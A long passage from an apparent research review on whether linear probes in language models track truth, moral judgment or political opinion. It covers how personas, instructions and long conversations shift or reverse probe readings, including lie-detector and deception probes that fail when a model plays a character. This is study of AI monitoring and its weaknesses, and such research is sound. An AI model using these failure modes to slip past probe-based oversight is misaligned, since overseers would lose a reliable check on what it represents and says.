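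All eight models have open weights, and they may adopt a persona more readily than some commercial assistants do. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) scored how fully models adopt a persona on a scale from 0 to 1. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. The personas included Voldemort and Stalin, and Claude may be more willing to play a Republican than those characters. Still, if a model hardly adopts the persona, a probe on it could look stable for that reason alone.

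### Do the readings match the model's answers?

Whether a probe that changes with the persona is malfunctioning or tracking the model's stance depends on what the model says in character.

Kozlowski and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B an open question about each claim ten times, and another model rated each reply as affirming the claim, denying it or neither. They also asked for a simple yes or no. With no system prompt, the model tended to endorse the liberal positions and challenge the conservative ones, as the probe readings would suggest. Under the conservative persona, the probes still classified many conservative factual claims as untrue. This also fits the answers, because the model rarely denied that climate change is real, even when playing a Republican.

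The climate example is some evidence against the explanation that the probes only measure how well a statement suits the character named in the prompt. Climate denial suits the stereotype of a conservative Republican, so under that explanation it should have scored high. Instead, the probes tended to score such claims as untrue, and the model didn't assert them. The example isn't decisive, because a score that added ordinary truth to fit with the character would also be low, since climate denial is false by the standards the probe was trained on.

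The comparison is also coarse, because it compares the probes' readings for a whole group of statements with the share of that group the model accepted. A stricter test would take only the conservative claims, split them by whether the model affirmed them under the conservative persona, and compare the readings of the two sets. The group labels are GPT-5-mini's predictions of what each side would endorse, so they can't replace the model's answers.

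On the moral items, the answers poorly match what the probe is supposed to measure. In the open format, the model received a message like "I want to do this", and the rating counted practical help as endorsement and refusal as a challenge. But a model can help someone buy a gun without judging the purchase to be right. The yes-or-no question, which asked whether the action was wrong, is closer to the probe's labels.

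Kozlowski and colleagues present the shifting readings as a problem for monitoring. They are a problem for a monitor meant to flag false claims whatever persona the model adopts, but the readings of a probe for the model's current stance should shift with the persona. Although these are truth and morality probes, their readings on contested statements come close to a stance, so this is the nearest thing to a test of whether probes track political opinions under a persona.

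### Why ordinary test data would have hidden the effect

Liberals and conservatives agree that *2001* isn't a romantic comedy and that lying to a supervisor about being sick is wrong. On such items, "true" and "accepted by the current persona" always have the same label. A probe that has learned either one will get the same items right under every persona, so held-out items of the same kind can't show which one it learned.

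A researcher who tested these probes under both personas using only ordinary statements would therefore have found accuracy above 90% nearly everywhere and concluded that the persona doesn't matter. Contested items need to be scored separately, because mixing in a few would barely change the overall accuracy. The truth test set had 1,840 ordinary claims. If the researcher had added 40 contested claims and the persona had reversed the reading on every one, overall accuracy would have fallen by about two percentage points.

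Kozlowski and colleagues' ordinary items leave out one useful case: a settled fact that the character denies. Two studies of truth probes cover it.

### Characters who deny settled facts

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five period types. They compared false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that an "aether" carries light waves, with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Then they applied a truth probe fitted on plain statements with no persona.

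The model always answered in character when asked who it was. For all 15 personas, the probe scored falsehoods that the character would have accepted slightly higher than other falsehoods, but not high enough to place them with the true statements. The system prompts also didn't lower the scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected. In Kozlowski and colleagues' study, by contrast, liberal claims went from scoring as mostly true to mostly untrue under the conservative persona.

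A natural explanation is that a persona has more influence where the model's default stance is less firmly fixed. That would be a problem for opinion probes, which deal almost entirely with contested statements. But the studies also read the activations at different points. Sturgeon and colleagues used the last token of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token before the reply, just before the model answers in character. The set-up can affect truth probes, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that an explicit instruction to assess truth shifts the directions they learn. Testing both sets of statements at both token positions would show whether token position explains the contrast.

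von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes keep to the default assistant's view when the model plays a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other characters who deny facts. They collected a true answer from the default assistant and a false one from the character for each question, then measured how well eight existing probes ranked the true answers above the false ones. Most did well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

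However, every false answer came with a persona prompt and every true answer with the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting only the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers under the persona's prompt and scored them again. They also built a set of questions in which the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right answer breaks it. For example, the model is told to give a sum in square brackets, and the two answers are "[11]" and "(13)", where 13 is the correct sum. The table shows the AUROCs for three of the existing probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

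| What the probe was trained on | Answers under separate prompts | Both answers under the persona's prompt | Right answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

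The low scores in the last column show that the existing probes treated compliance as truth, since they ranked wrong answers that followed the instruction above right answers that didn't. Compliance could also explain the political results. A conservative stance complies with the instruction to respond as a Republican, so a truth probe that partly detects compliance would score it as true under that prompt and untrue under the liberal one. Kozlowski and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule this out.

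The new probe in the last row suggests a remedy. von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, and labeled each reply by whether it was factually correct. In these examples a reply that complies is incorrect, so the probe can't rely on compliance. An opinion researcher could do the same by ordering the model to argue against its usual side and labeling each reply by the default assistant's stance. The resulting probe would measure the assistant's position even when the model is playing a character, so it would be unsuitable for measuring the character's position.

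Removing the known confusions may not be enough. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the compliance test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers were given under the persona's prompt, so something those tests don't cover must have affected it.

### Where in the network personas separate

How much of this effect a researcher sees depends on the layer. In Kozlowski and colleagues' eight models, the gap between the readings under the two personas was close to zero in the early layers and appeared by 40–50% of the way through. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, found large differences somewhat later, in the final third of three models with 32 layers each. They measured the distance between activations for statements that a given type of person would and wouldn't agree with, covering 14 political,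 ethical and personality types, and didn't use system prompts.

Distances exaggerate the effect of depth because activations usually grow longer from layer to layer. A measure of separation that doesn't depend on length rose less for the personality types in Llama 3 8B, from 0.50–0.64 in an early layer to 0.79–0.81 in the last (1 would be perfect separation). The general pattern still matches that of the system prompts.

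Cintas and colleagues also looked in the last layer for the individual numbers in the activation that mark each type. The four political types had the most distinctive sets, with 2.1–5.5% of the numbers belonging to one type alone. For the five ethical theories this was at most 1.4%, and all five shared 17.6% of the numbers. This suggests that political viewpoints are easier to tell apart than moral theories. As with the tweets, though, the model was reading partisan text rather than taking a side.

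A late layer therefore gives a probe the best chance of following a political persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports a related effect for character traits. Refitting the direction for a trait such as assertiveness under different personas produced different directions, and these differences were associated with differences in how well the probes worked.

### Fitting probes in persona coordinates

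If personas shape so much of the activity in the later layers, a probe restricted to the directions along which personas differ might generalize better. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried this for deception and sycophancy. They adapted a method from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which mapped hundreds of characters inside chat models to locate the default assistant among them.

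For deception, the researchers chose eight devious characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist, and a default assistant. Each character answered ten questions about what to disclose, under two versions of its instructions. The researchers averaged the activations over all the reply tokens to get one vector per character. They then subtracted the mean vector from each and ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the characters differ most. They built the sycophancy axes the same way from five flatterers and five critics.

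The main direction, $u_1$, separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones in both cases, with the default assistant near the harmless group. To make a probe, they kept the top three directions and fitted a logistic regression on an activation's position along each. This is the same as requiring the weights to have the form

$$w = c_1 u_1 + c_2 u_2 + c_3 u_3$$

so that fitting has to find only three numbers, besides the constant, instead of the 3,072 in an activation of Llama 3.2 3B. The probe can't use a quirk of the training data unless the quirk lies along one of those directions.

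Mahadik and Skapars tested the probes on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, training on one and testing on another. The persona coordinates improved transfer for most pairs, especially those where an ordinary probe had done badly. Some scores got worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, as we'd expect if the ordinary probe had relied on that dataset's quirks. Axes built from the deceptive and sycophantic characters together also helped probes transfer between the two behaviors. Part of the benefit could come from having so few weights to fit, since the training sets had only 84 to 599 examples. Mahadik and Skapars also compared their axes with random directions and with the main directions of the datasets, and they conclude that personas are a useful starting point for probes that transfer. Their evidence comes from two small Llama models.

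They didn't test opinions, and the method may suit opinions less well. A deceptive reply has a lot in common with a deceptive character, so a direction that identifies the character helps to identify the reply. Axes built from liberal and conservative characters would show which character the model is playing, and the Republican system prompt might push the score toward "conservative" on every statement. That would be correct on most issues but wrong on climate change, where the model didn't take the expected side. A researcher who already knows the system prompt needs a probe mainly for exceptions like that. The method also averages over a finished reply, when anyone can already read the stance in the text. A fair test would use the last token before the reply and include many statements on which the conservative persona sides with liberals.

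## Can a conversation change the reading without a persona instruction?

A one-sentence instruction to adopt a political persona can reverse a probe's readings on contested statements. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a conversation can have the same effect without such an instruction. They fitted "factuality" and "ethics" directions in Gemma 3 27B and checked the factuality direction again after long conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious. After these conversations, the direction scored non-factual answers above factual ones on questions tied to the conversation, while its readings on generic facts stayed roughly stable.

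### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues trained their probes on yes/no questions with the answers written in. They fitted a logistic regression to the model's activations at the answer word to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, or ethical answers from unethical ones. "Yes" was correct as often as "No", so a probe couldn't do well just by recognizing the word "Yes".

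They summarize the readings with a margin score, the probe's raw score for the factual answer minus its raw score for the other one:

$$m = s_{\text{factual}} - s_{\text{other}} = w \cdot (x_{\text{factual}} - x_{\text{other}})$$

The margin is positive when the probe ranks the two answers correctly and negative when it reverses them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Question | Factual answer | Scores before ("Yes", "No") | Margin before | Scores after ("Yes", "No") | Margin after |
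|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Moon smaller than the Earth? | Yes | +3, −2 | +5 | +2, −3 | +5 |
| Do you have subjective experience? | No | −2, +2 | +4 | +1, −3 | −4 |

In the first row, the conversation lowers both scores by 1, so the margin between them doesn't change. In the second row, the order of the answers flips and the margin becomes negative. A new answer format or language can shift both scores equally, but an equal shift cancels out of the margin and so can't make it negative. The real consciousness conversation pushed both answers somewhat toward "non-factual" and also reversed their order.

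### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first ran a crude test using a short script in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In its scripted replies, the model says that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After a few turns like these, both directions had reversed. Qwen3 14B gave the same result with more noise.

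Gemma's own answers reversed too, from 99.0% correct on general factual questions with no earlier conversation to 11.8% in the opposite-day conversation. This suggests that the original directions partly measured which answer the model was about to give. With no earlier conversation, that answer is nearly always the factual one, so the training questions gave no way to separate the two.

The researchers responded by adding opposite-day examples to the training data, labeled by what is really true. Like the orders to answer wrongly in von Klinski and colleagues' training data, these examples penalize a probe that only predicts what the model will say. The refitted direction still had to be tested in other conversations, because results on a framing used in training don't show how the probe does on a new one.

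### Longer conversations

The new tests were longer conversations, including the one about consciousness and another about chakras, the energy centers of Indian spiritual traditions. The researchers took some scripts from earlier work and had Gemini 2.5 write others. They added a question after each exchange and scored both answers.

The refitted direction still reversed on questions tied to the conversation. A direction fitted without the opposite-day examples gave similar readings, so adding them had made little difference. Training against one misleading framing therefore did not protect the probe against a different one.

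This table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct, in percent.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The model's answers changed on the same questions as the probe's readings. As with the political personas, the reversal means that the probe fails as a monitor of false claims but tracks the model's current stance, at least for these sets of questions as a whole.

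The line between generic and relevant questions is not perfectly sharp. The chakras conversation also lowered accuracy on questions about the model's identity, from 90.0% to 63.3%. A researcher who wants a set of questions that should stay stable has to check that the conversation doesn't affect them.

The choice of layer doesn't explain the result, since the conditions kept the same order once factuality became readable at around layers 24 to 26. Model size may matter more. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little reliable change, although it may be worse at using a long context. A robustness test on a small model could therefore be falsely reassuring.

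Lampinen and colleagues also tried fitting probes without labels. They kept the 70 of 100 runs whose probes classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. After a conversation, these probes often did worse than chance even on generic questions, so the readings were less robust without labels.

### What drives the reversal

Lampinen and colleagues let Gemma write its own side of a conversation, in case the reversal with replayed scripts was only a reaction to text the model would never have written. The readings reversed in a similar way, so the effect doesn't depend on who wrote the assistant's turns.

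In a scripted debate, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the factuality reading swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. By then the context contained both sides' arguments, so the swing can't come from a slow build-up of one-sided text. It could still come partly from the latest text, which was written for the side that had just spoken.

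A single exchange could also undo part of a reversal. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its replies. In the scripted response, the model criticizes itself for reinforcing misleading ideas. The chakra readings moved substantially back toward the correct answers, but the margin did not rise above chance. The margin on generic questions also shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% correctly. The researchers hadn't expected this smaller margin and suggest that playing a self-critic may make the model less confident in general.

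Conversations in which the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one had a much weaker effect. A story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the readings. A story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious changed them more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness did. Long, strange text is evidently not enough to produce a large change. Lampinen and colleagues infer that the effect depends on whether the conversation casts the model itself in a role or has it narrate one. Two stories are weak evidence for that, and their content differs from that of the other conversations. Putting the same claims into a story and into a conversation would better separate the effect of role from that of content.

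The main readings come from the "Yes" or "No" itself, when the answer has already been given, so they can't show whether the direction influences the answer. For the steering experiment, the researchers therefore fitted another direction at the token just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, steering along it made the model more inclined to answer "Yes" to every question. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more inclined to answer "No". On the consciousness questions, steering had much the same effect before and after the conversation. A steering direction that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

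### Text placed before a statement

Ordinary supporting text can also change a truth probe's reading, even when the model isn't told to play a role. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put premises before hypotheses, such as "Four children are playing in some water" before "The children are wet". They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and tested them with the premises added.

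The probes' outputs moved in the right direction. For Llama 2 7B on school science questions, a logistic-regression probe gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. But premises that should have made no difference also changed its output. Premises made of random characters shifted individual probabilities by about 104% as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises by about 90%. For the best probe trained with premises included, these figures fell to 52% and 58%.

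Schouten and colleagues also compared a model before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the later layers of the tuned version, the readings depended much more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. If so, a conversation full of confident claims could shift a reading.

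To see what happens geometrically, let $v$ be the activation for the true answer minus the activation for the false one. Lampinen and colleagues' margin is then

$$m = w \cdot v = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the probe's direction and $v$. Making $v$ longer strengthens the reading but can't reverse it. A reversal requires $v$ to turn until it is more than 90 degrees from $w$.

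Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how $v$ turns and lengthens when relevant text precedes a statement. They instructed four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute each statement and recorded the activations just before the reply. The vectors with and without the added text were nearly perpendicular in the early layers. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers without reaching zero, then either leveled off or grew again in the later layers.

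The added text also tended to lengthen $v$. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of squared lengths ranged from 1.01 to 1.34 across eight datasets, but the other models gave mixed results. Text that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned $v$ more than text that agreed with it.

The dataset closest to politics contains 907 claims checked by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization. With these claims, the angle again grew in the later layers of three of the four models. In the final layer of the two larger models, relevant text turned $v$ by 12 to 21 degrees more than random or mismatched text did.

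A large change in a vector's direction doesn't prove that a fixed probe would fail, and neither does a low cosine between two probes. Adarsh and colleagues compared the vectors with each other but didn't apply a probe from one condition to the other. Still, their results favor the middle layers for a probe that has to work with and without added text.

### From consciousness to a wealth tax

Whether a language model has subjective experience is much closer to a matter of opinion than the size of the Moon is. No measurement settles it, experts disagree, and calling one answer factual is a choice by the researchers. A model's default answer depends heavily on how its developer trained it, as does its default view on taxing large fortunes.

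Questions about experience are about "you", whereas the merits of a wealth tax don't depend on who is speaking. If a conversation has the model speaking as a conscious machine, "Yes" may be the right answer about that character, and the reading could change without any change of view about language models. The chakras result helps address this problem, because the readings also reversed on claims about chakras, which concern the world and not the speaker.

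The topic may also have made a change of role unusually likely. *The Assistant Axis* reports on conversations of up to 15 turns with three models and no system prompt. The models' activations stayed close to those of the default assistant during coding and writing help but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or the model's self-awareness. The latest user message predicted much of the model's position (53–77% of the variance) but little of the change since its previous reply (10%). That fits the quick swings in the consciousness debate. The study didn't include political conversations, and a calm discussion of tax policy may well be closer to writing help than to a discussion of machine consciousness.

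The models' political answers change during conversations even when nobody assigns a persona. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed their views over several turns, and DeepSeek's replies on abortion leaned further toward the user's side with each statement. On a ten-point scale, each step in the user's position shifted the first reply by 0.35 points and the fourth by 1.08. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept their positions whatever the user said, so answers again shifted more on contested questions than on settled ones.

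Reading alone can change a model's stated political positions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 51 political survey questions before and after the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. The shift in stated positions ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. This fits poorly with the idea that only a role changes a stance, although a political treatise, unlike a science-fiction story, argues for its position in earnest. Geng and colleagues measured answers and actions, not activations, so we don't know what a probe would have shown.

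A conversation may also shift a model's political opinion without reversing it. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 289 conversations over five turns, and the model's verdict stayed the same throughout in only 31.5% of them. But the most common changes were from neutral to agreement (76 cases) and from neutral to disagreement (63 cases). If a probe tracked such a change, its margin would start near zero and grow in one direction, which is harder to tell from noise than a change of sign.

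Agreement with another speaker is the closest thing to a political stance that researchers have tracked inside a model over a conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a new agreement direction at each turn of a discussion. Directions from neighboring turns were the most similar, and the direction shifted systematically as the discussion went on. Because the direction was refitted at each turn, these results don't show how badly a probe trained on the first turn would do at turn ten, but they are a reason to train on examples from many turns, as the researchers did for their main analysis.

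The main evidence against large shifts comes from Sturgeon and colleagues. Besides using system prompts, they gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 first-person questions and answers about a historical figure's life, without naming the figure. The more of these the model received, the more it answered in character. Yet the truth probe's readings hardly changed, as with the system prompts.

One possible reason is that the biographical answers set up a character without discussing the claims being tested, much as the chakras conversation left most general facts alone. Another is that the probe read each statement in the user's turn, where the model isn't the one asserting it. This is less likely, because the results barely changed when the researchers placed the statements in the assistant's turn.

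If that is right, ten turns in the voice of a factory owner could affect the probe's reading on a later question about taxing large fortunes in quite different ways, depending on the scene. The reading might barely change after a scene about his childhood and his machines, but reverse after one in which he argues with the tax collector.

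## What does transfer, or its failure, show about whether the model holds an opinion?

Suppose a probe fitted on the default assistant indicates support for a yearly tax on large fortunes. The reading stays the same when a researcher rewords the statement or translates it into Spanish, but it reverses when the system prompt assigns the model the persona of a conservative Republican. At least three explanations fit most of this pattern, and they differ on whether there is an opinion and, if so, whose it is.

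### Opinion, persona or artifact

The model may have a stable opinion. If so, training left it with one view of the tax, and a framing changes what the model writes but not that view, just as an actor can play a Republican and still vote for the Democrats. Two earlier results fit this explanation well. When Weeber and colleagues trained models on English manifestos alone, the answers shifted in all five languages, as we would expect if the model had one opinion across languages. Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probe hardly moved while Llama was answering in character.

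The probe may instead detect an evaluation the model makes on behalf of the current persona. The model would then use the same machinery to score things as favorable or unfavorable to whichever character is speaking, and the default assistant would be one of many such characters. This would explain why Gilg and colleagues' preference probe partly followed personas it wasn't fitted on, why it reversed on harmful exchanges under an evil persona, and why one direction steered the choices of six different characters.

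The last possibility is that the probe has learned an artifact of the training prompts, such as a wording, topic or format that correlated with the labels. This can explain successful transfer too, because researchers usually build the new prompts from the old ones, keeping the same topics and the same cue before the reply. Noël's results support this concern, since the directions for evaluation awareness changed with the wrapper even though the tasks were identical.

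| | Paraphrase | Translation | Persona that reverses the answers | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable opinion | same reading | same side, perhaps with shifted scores | same reading, although the answers reverse | changes answers the model gives as itself, with less effect on answers a role dictates |
| Persona's evaluation | same reading | same side, if the language doesn't change the persona | reading reverses with the answers | moves every persona toward the favored side |
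| Prompt artifact | same reading only if the learned feature survives | often fails, unless the topic alone is enough | changes with the words of the prompt, whether or not the answers change | changes style or format, or works only on prompts like the training ones |

The first two rows barely differ for paraphrase and translation, so testing more paraphrases won't distinguish between them. Testing with a persona can, but only on statements where the persona changes the model's answer.

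Different explanations may also hold for different topics in the same model. Llama rarely denied climate change even when playing a Republican, while its probe readings on contested moral questions followed the persona. It could have a fairly firm view on climate change and only the persona's view on those moral questions.

### Success for one purpose, failure for another

Gilg and colleagues treat a change in a fixed probe's reading across personas as a success, because the probe is tracking what the model currently prefers. Kozlowski and colleagues see the same kind of change as a warning. They suggest that a monitor could classify a claim as false under the assistant persona but true under a more sympathetic one, and so fail to flag it.

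Kozlowski and colleagues note that the model's behavior shifts along with the probe's readings, and Gilg and colleagues list persona-dependent readings among the problems for safety probes. These findings are compatible, but the two groups have different uses for the probe in mind.

Suppose a company runs a chat model as a conservative radio host. A campaign group wants to know whether the host is inclined against the wealth tax, so a probe whose reading shifts to opposition under this persona gives the right answer. For this purpose, the probe needs to be labeled with the host's answers. The model's developer wants to know whether the latest round of training has changed the model's default politics, and would like to find out from logs of whatever characters customers have set up. The same shift makes the probe useless to the developer, because it tracks the host's opinion. The developer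 needs a probe labeled with the default assistant's answers and fitted on prompts where the host and the default assistant disagree.

A small political result from Gilg and colleagues shows that whether a probe succeeds depends on what it is supposed to track. They turned American survey questions into first-person statements typical of one party's supporters, wrote them into the assistant's turn, and scored them with the probe they had fitted on choices between tasks. On Qwen, the gap between Democratic and Republican statements changed sign with the partisan prompt. On Gemma, the gap shrank by different amounts under the two prompts but did not cleanly reverse. The probe therefore succeeds on Qwen if it is supposed to follow the character, but fails badly there if it is supposed to report the default assistant's politics. On Gemma, it falls short of following the character.

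Oddly, the two models' results were the opposite of those in the harm test, where only Gemma's readings cleanly reversed. We therefore can't say that either model's readings depend on the persona in general. With no persona, the text encoder separated the two parties' statements about as well as the preference probe did, so the probe's separation is no evidence of a political evaluation.

### Is the default assistant "the model"?

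The developer in this example treats the default assistant's stance as the model's own. Two accounts of what chat models are give different reasons to be cautious about doing so.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, propose describing a chat model as playing a character. Words like "believes" then apply to the character, so we can use them without supposing that the underlying network believes anything. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. The model replies that it has thought of an object, but it hasn't settled on one, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well. In their terms, the model maintains a superposition of characters, which the conversation gradually narrows.

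Similarly, before anyone asks about the wealth tax, the conversation may be compatible with an assistant that supports the tax and with one that opposes it. A probe score near zero could then mean that the model could still play either assistant, rather than that it is playing a neutral one. Repeated sampling would help tell these apart, since a model that could play either should give both answers across samples, while one playing a neutral assistant should keep declining to choose.

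*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the Assistant a larger role. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with that character, and its traits explain much of what the model does. The Assistant could therefore have a fairly stable opinion on the wealth tax as a result of training, but that opinion would not persist when the model simulated another character.

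That seems the most natural reading of the evidence from personas and long conversations. It is a version of the second explanation in which training has made one persona unusually firm. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of the rival picture, in which a single "Shoggoth" lies behind every persona. They also suggest that personas are more likely than models to have morally important interests, since these seem to require broadly consistent preferences.

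### Transfer without an opinion

A probe can transfer because the old and new prompts share text content. The text-encoder baseline and the use of labels taken from the model's answers, rather than from the statement's slant, guard against this.

A generic good–bad axis is harder to rule out. Gilg and colleagues cite Lu, Song and Wang (2025), who found a single "valence–assent axis" in a Qwen model that controlled its choices on value judgments, sentiment and the truth of statements. A probe that reads such an axis would transfer almost anywhere. It would also score "Every child deserves a warm meal at school" as something the model supports, even though the axis doesn't represent any view on school budgets.

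To check for this, a researcher needs unpleasant-sounding statements that the model supports and pleasant-sounding ones that it opposes. For example, the model may support "Courts should jail people who hide fortunes from the tax office" and oppose "Every family should get a free beach holiday from the state." The researcher can also build a good–bad axis from single words, as Kozlowski and colleagues do, and test whether the opinion probe predicts the model's answers better than that axis does. If steering along the good–bad axis changes the answers on the wealth tax as much as steering along the probe's direction does, there is little reason to call the probe's direction an opinion.

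Gilg and colleagues argue that their probes can't be measuring only how good a task is in general, because the predictions still correlated with the training persona's utilities (0.67) after controlling for those of the persona being played. They say a shared "task goodness" direction would have left almost no correlation.

This doesn't follow. Suppose half the variance in every persona's utilities is shared goodness and half is private taste, and a probe reads only the goodness. Two personas' utilities then correlate at 0.5, and the probe's predictions correlate with each persona's utilities at $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. After controlling for the evaluated persona, the correlation with the training persona is

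$$\frac{0.71 - 0.71 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.5)(1 - 0.25)}} \approx 0.58$$

A probe that reads only goodness would therefore leave a large remainder as well. The raw predictions support the conclusion better. They correlated at 0.674 with the training persona's utilities and at only 0.375 with the Assistant's, and there is no obvious reason why a probe for shared goodness would match the training persona's utilities more closely.

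Steering provides some further evidence. Gilg and colleagues could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, against its instructions, by steering toward the harmless one. This still worked when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier turn. So the direction doesn't simply make the model obey its prompt. However, a direction that represents "good" would have the same effect.

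### Failure with the opinion intact

A probe can fail to transfer even when the model's opinion is stable, because the encoding of that opinion may have shifted or rotated, as can happen between languages. If it has shifted, the probe will have a high AUROC but poor accuracy at the old threshold. To check for a rotation, the researcher can refit the probe in the new framing, or align the two framings' activations using unlabeled statements and try the old probe again.

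Refitting the probe shows only that the stance is readable in the new framing, not that the model uses the same representation in both. To test for a shared representation, researchers can take the average activation under the persona for statements the model supports, subtract the average for statements it opposes, and add the difference to the default assistant's activations. If the default assistant becomes more favorable to whatever it is asked about, the two framings share a representation that affects the model's answers, even though the fixed probe missed it.

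A failed transfer may also be a matter of too few test statements. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* studies probes for social bias, and *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size before the test and reporting a null result from a smaller sample as underpowered. If a probe's true AUROC is $A$, and the test statements divide evenly into supported and opposed, the number needed is about

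$$n \geq \frac{(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})^2}{3\,(A - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, $\gamma$ is the accepted rate of misses, and each $z$ is the matching point on the normal curve. With 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the numerator is about 6.2. An AUROC of 0.60 then takes about 206 statements to detect, and 0.55 takes more than 800. A test on 48 statements, the number of referenda in Barmettler's study, would reliably detect only an AUROC of about 0.71 or higher.

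### Standards for a belief when there is no right answer

Philosophers have asked a similar question about factual beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements that a representation should meet before we treat it as a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The readings should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
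- **Coherence.** They should agree across rewordings and respect logic, including negation and combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of decoding should work across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model should draw on the representation, in the way one draws on a belief, when it produces its output.

Accuracy is the one criterion that doesn't apply to opinions. Herrmann and Levinstein keep contested claims, such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", out of accuracy tests. They compare the problem to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we would start with whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later.

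The nearest substitute for accuracy is agreement with the model's own answers in framings where it answers openly. This requirement is weaker, because accuracy is required partly on the grounds that true beliefs help explain why a model performs so well, and a view on the wealth tax doesn't explain any comparable success.

Coherence can still be tested for opinions, but the rules are looser than for facts. The test doesn't need an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. With opinions, a model that has no view can reject both "The government should tax large fortunes" and "The government should not tax large fortunes", so two low scores are acceptable while two high ones are not. Also, someone who would support either of two taxes need not support having both at once.

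Coherence alone is also not enough to identify a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true". The political equivalent would be "most progressives would agree with this", which could pass every test of rewording and negation without being the model's own view.

Uniformity needs little change to apply to opinions, and a researcher can test it by fitting a probe on statements about taxes and applying it to statements about policing. Herrmann and Levinstein meant uniformity across topics, not personas, but they want coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way. If probe readings are evaluations on behalf of a persona, they could meet that standard within each persona and fail it across personas. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also stay stable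 during a conversation.

The evidence must therefore come mostly from how the model uses the representation. For a fact, we can push the representation from true to false and check whether the model gets worse at its task. In one of their examples, a model that no longer represents umbrellas as keeping people dry would recommend a newspaper for the rain. For an opinion, neither direction counts as worse, but the effects of the change should still be consistent with each other. After steering toward support for the wealth tax, the model should rank budget proposals, advise a legislator and grade essays on the tax differently, but its estimate of how many people would pay should not change.

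The evidence from politics is mixed by this standard. Kim and colleagues reversed the slant of many essays by steering the model, but steering in either direction produced support for the nuclear energy law and changed only the reasons given.

### When the model keeps its view to itself

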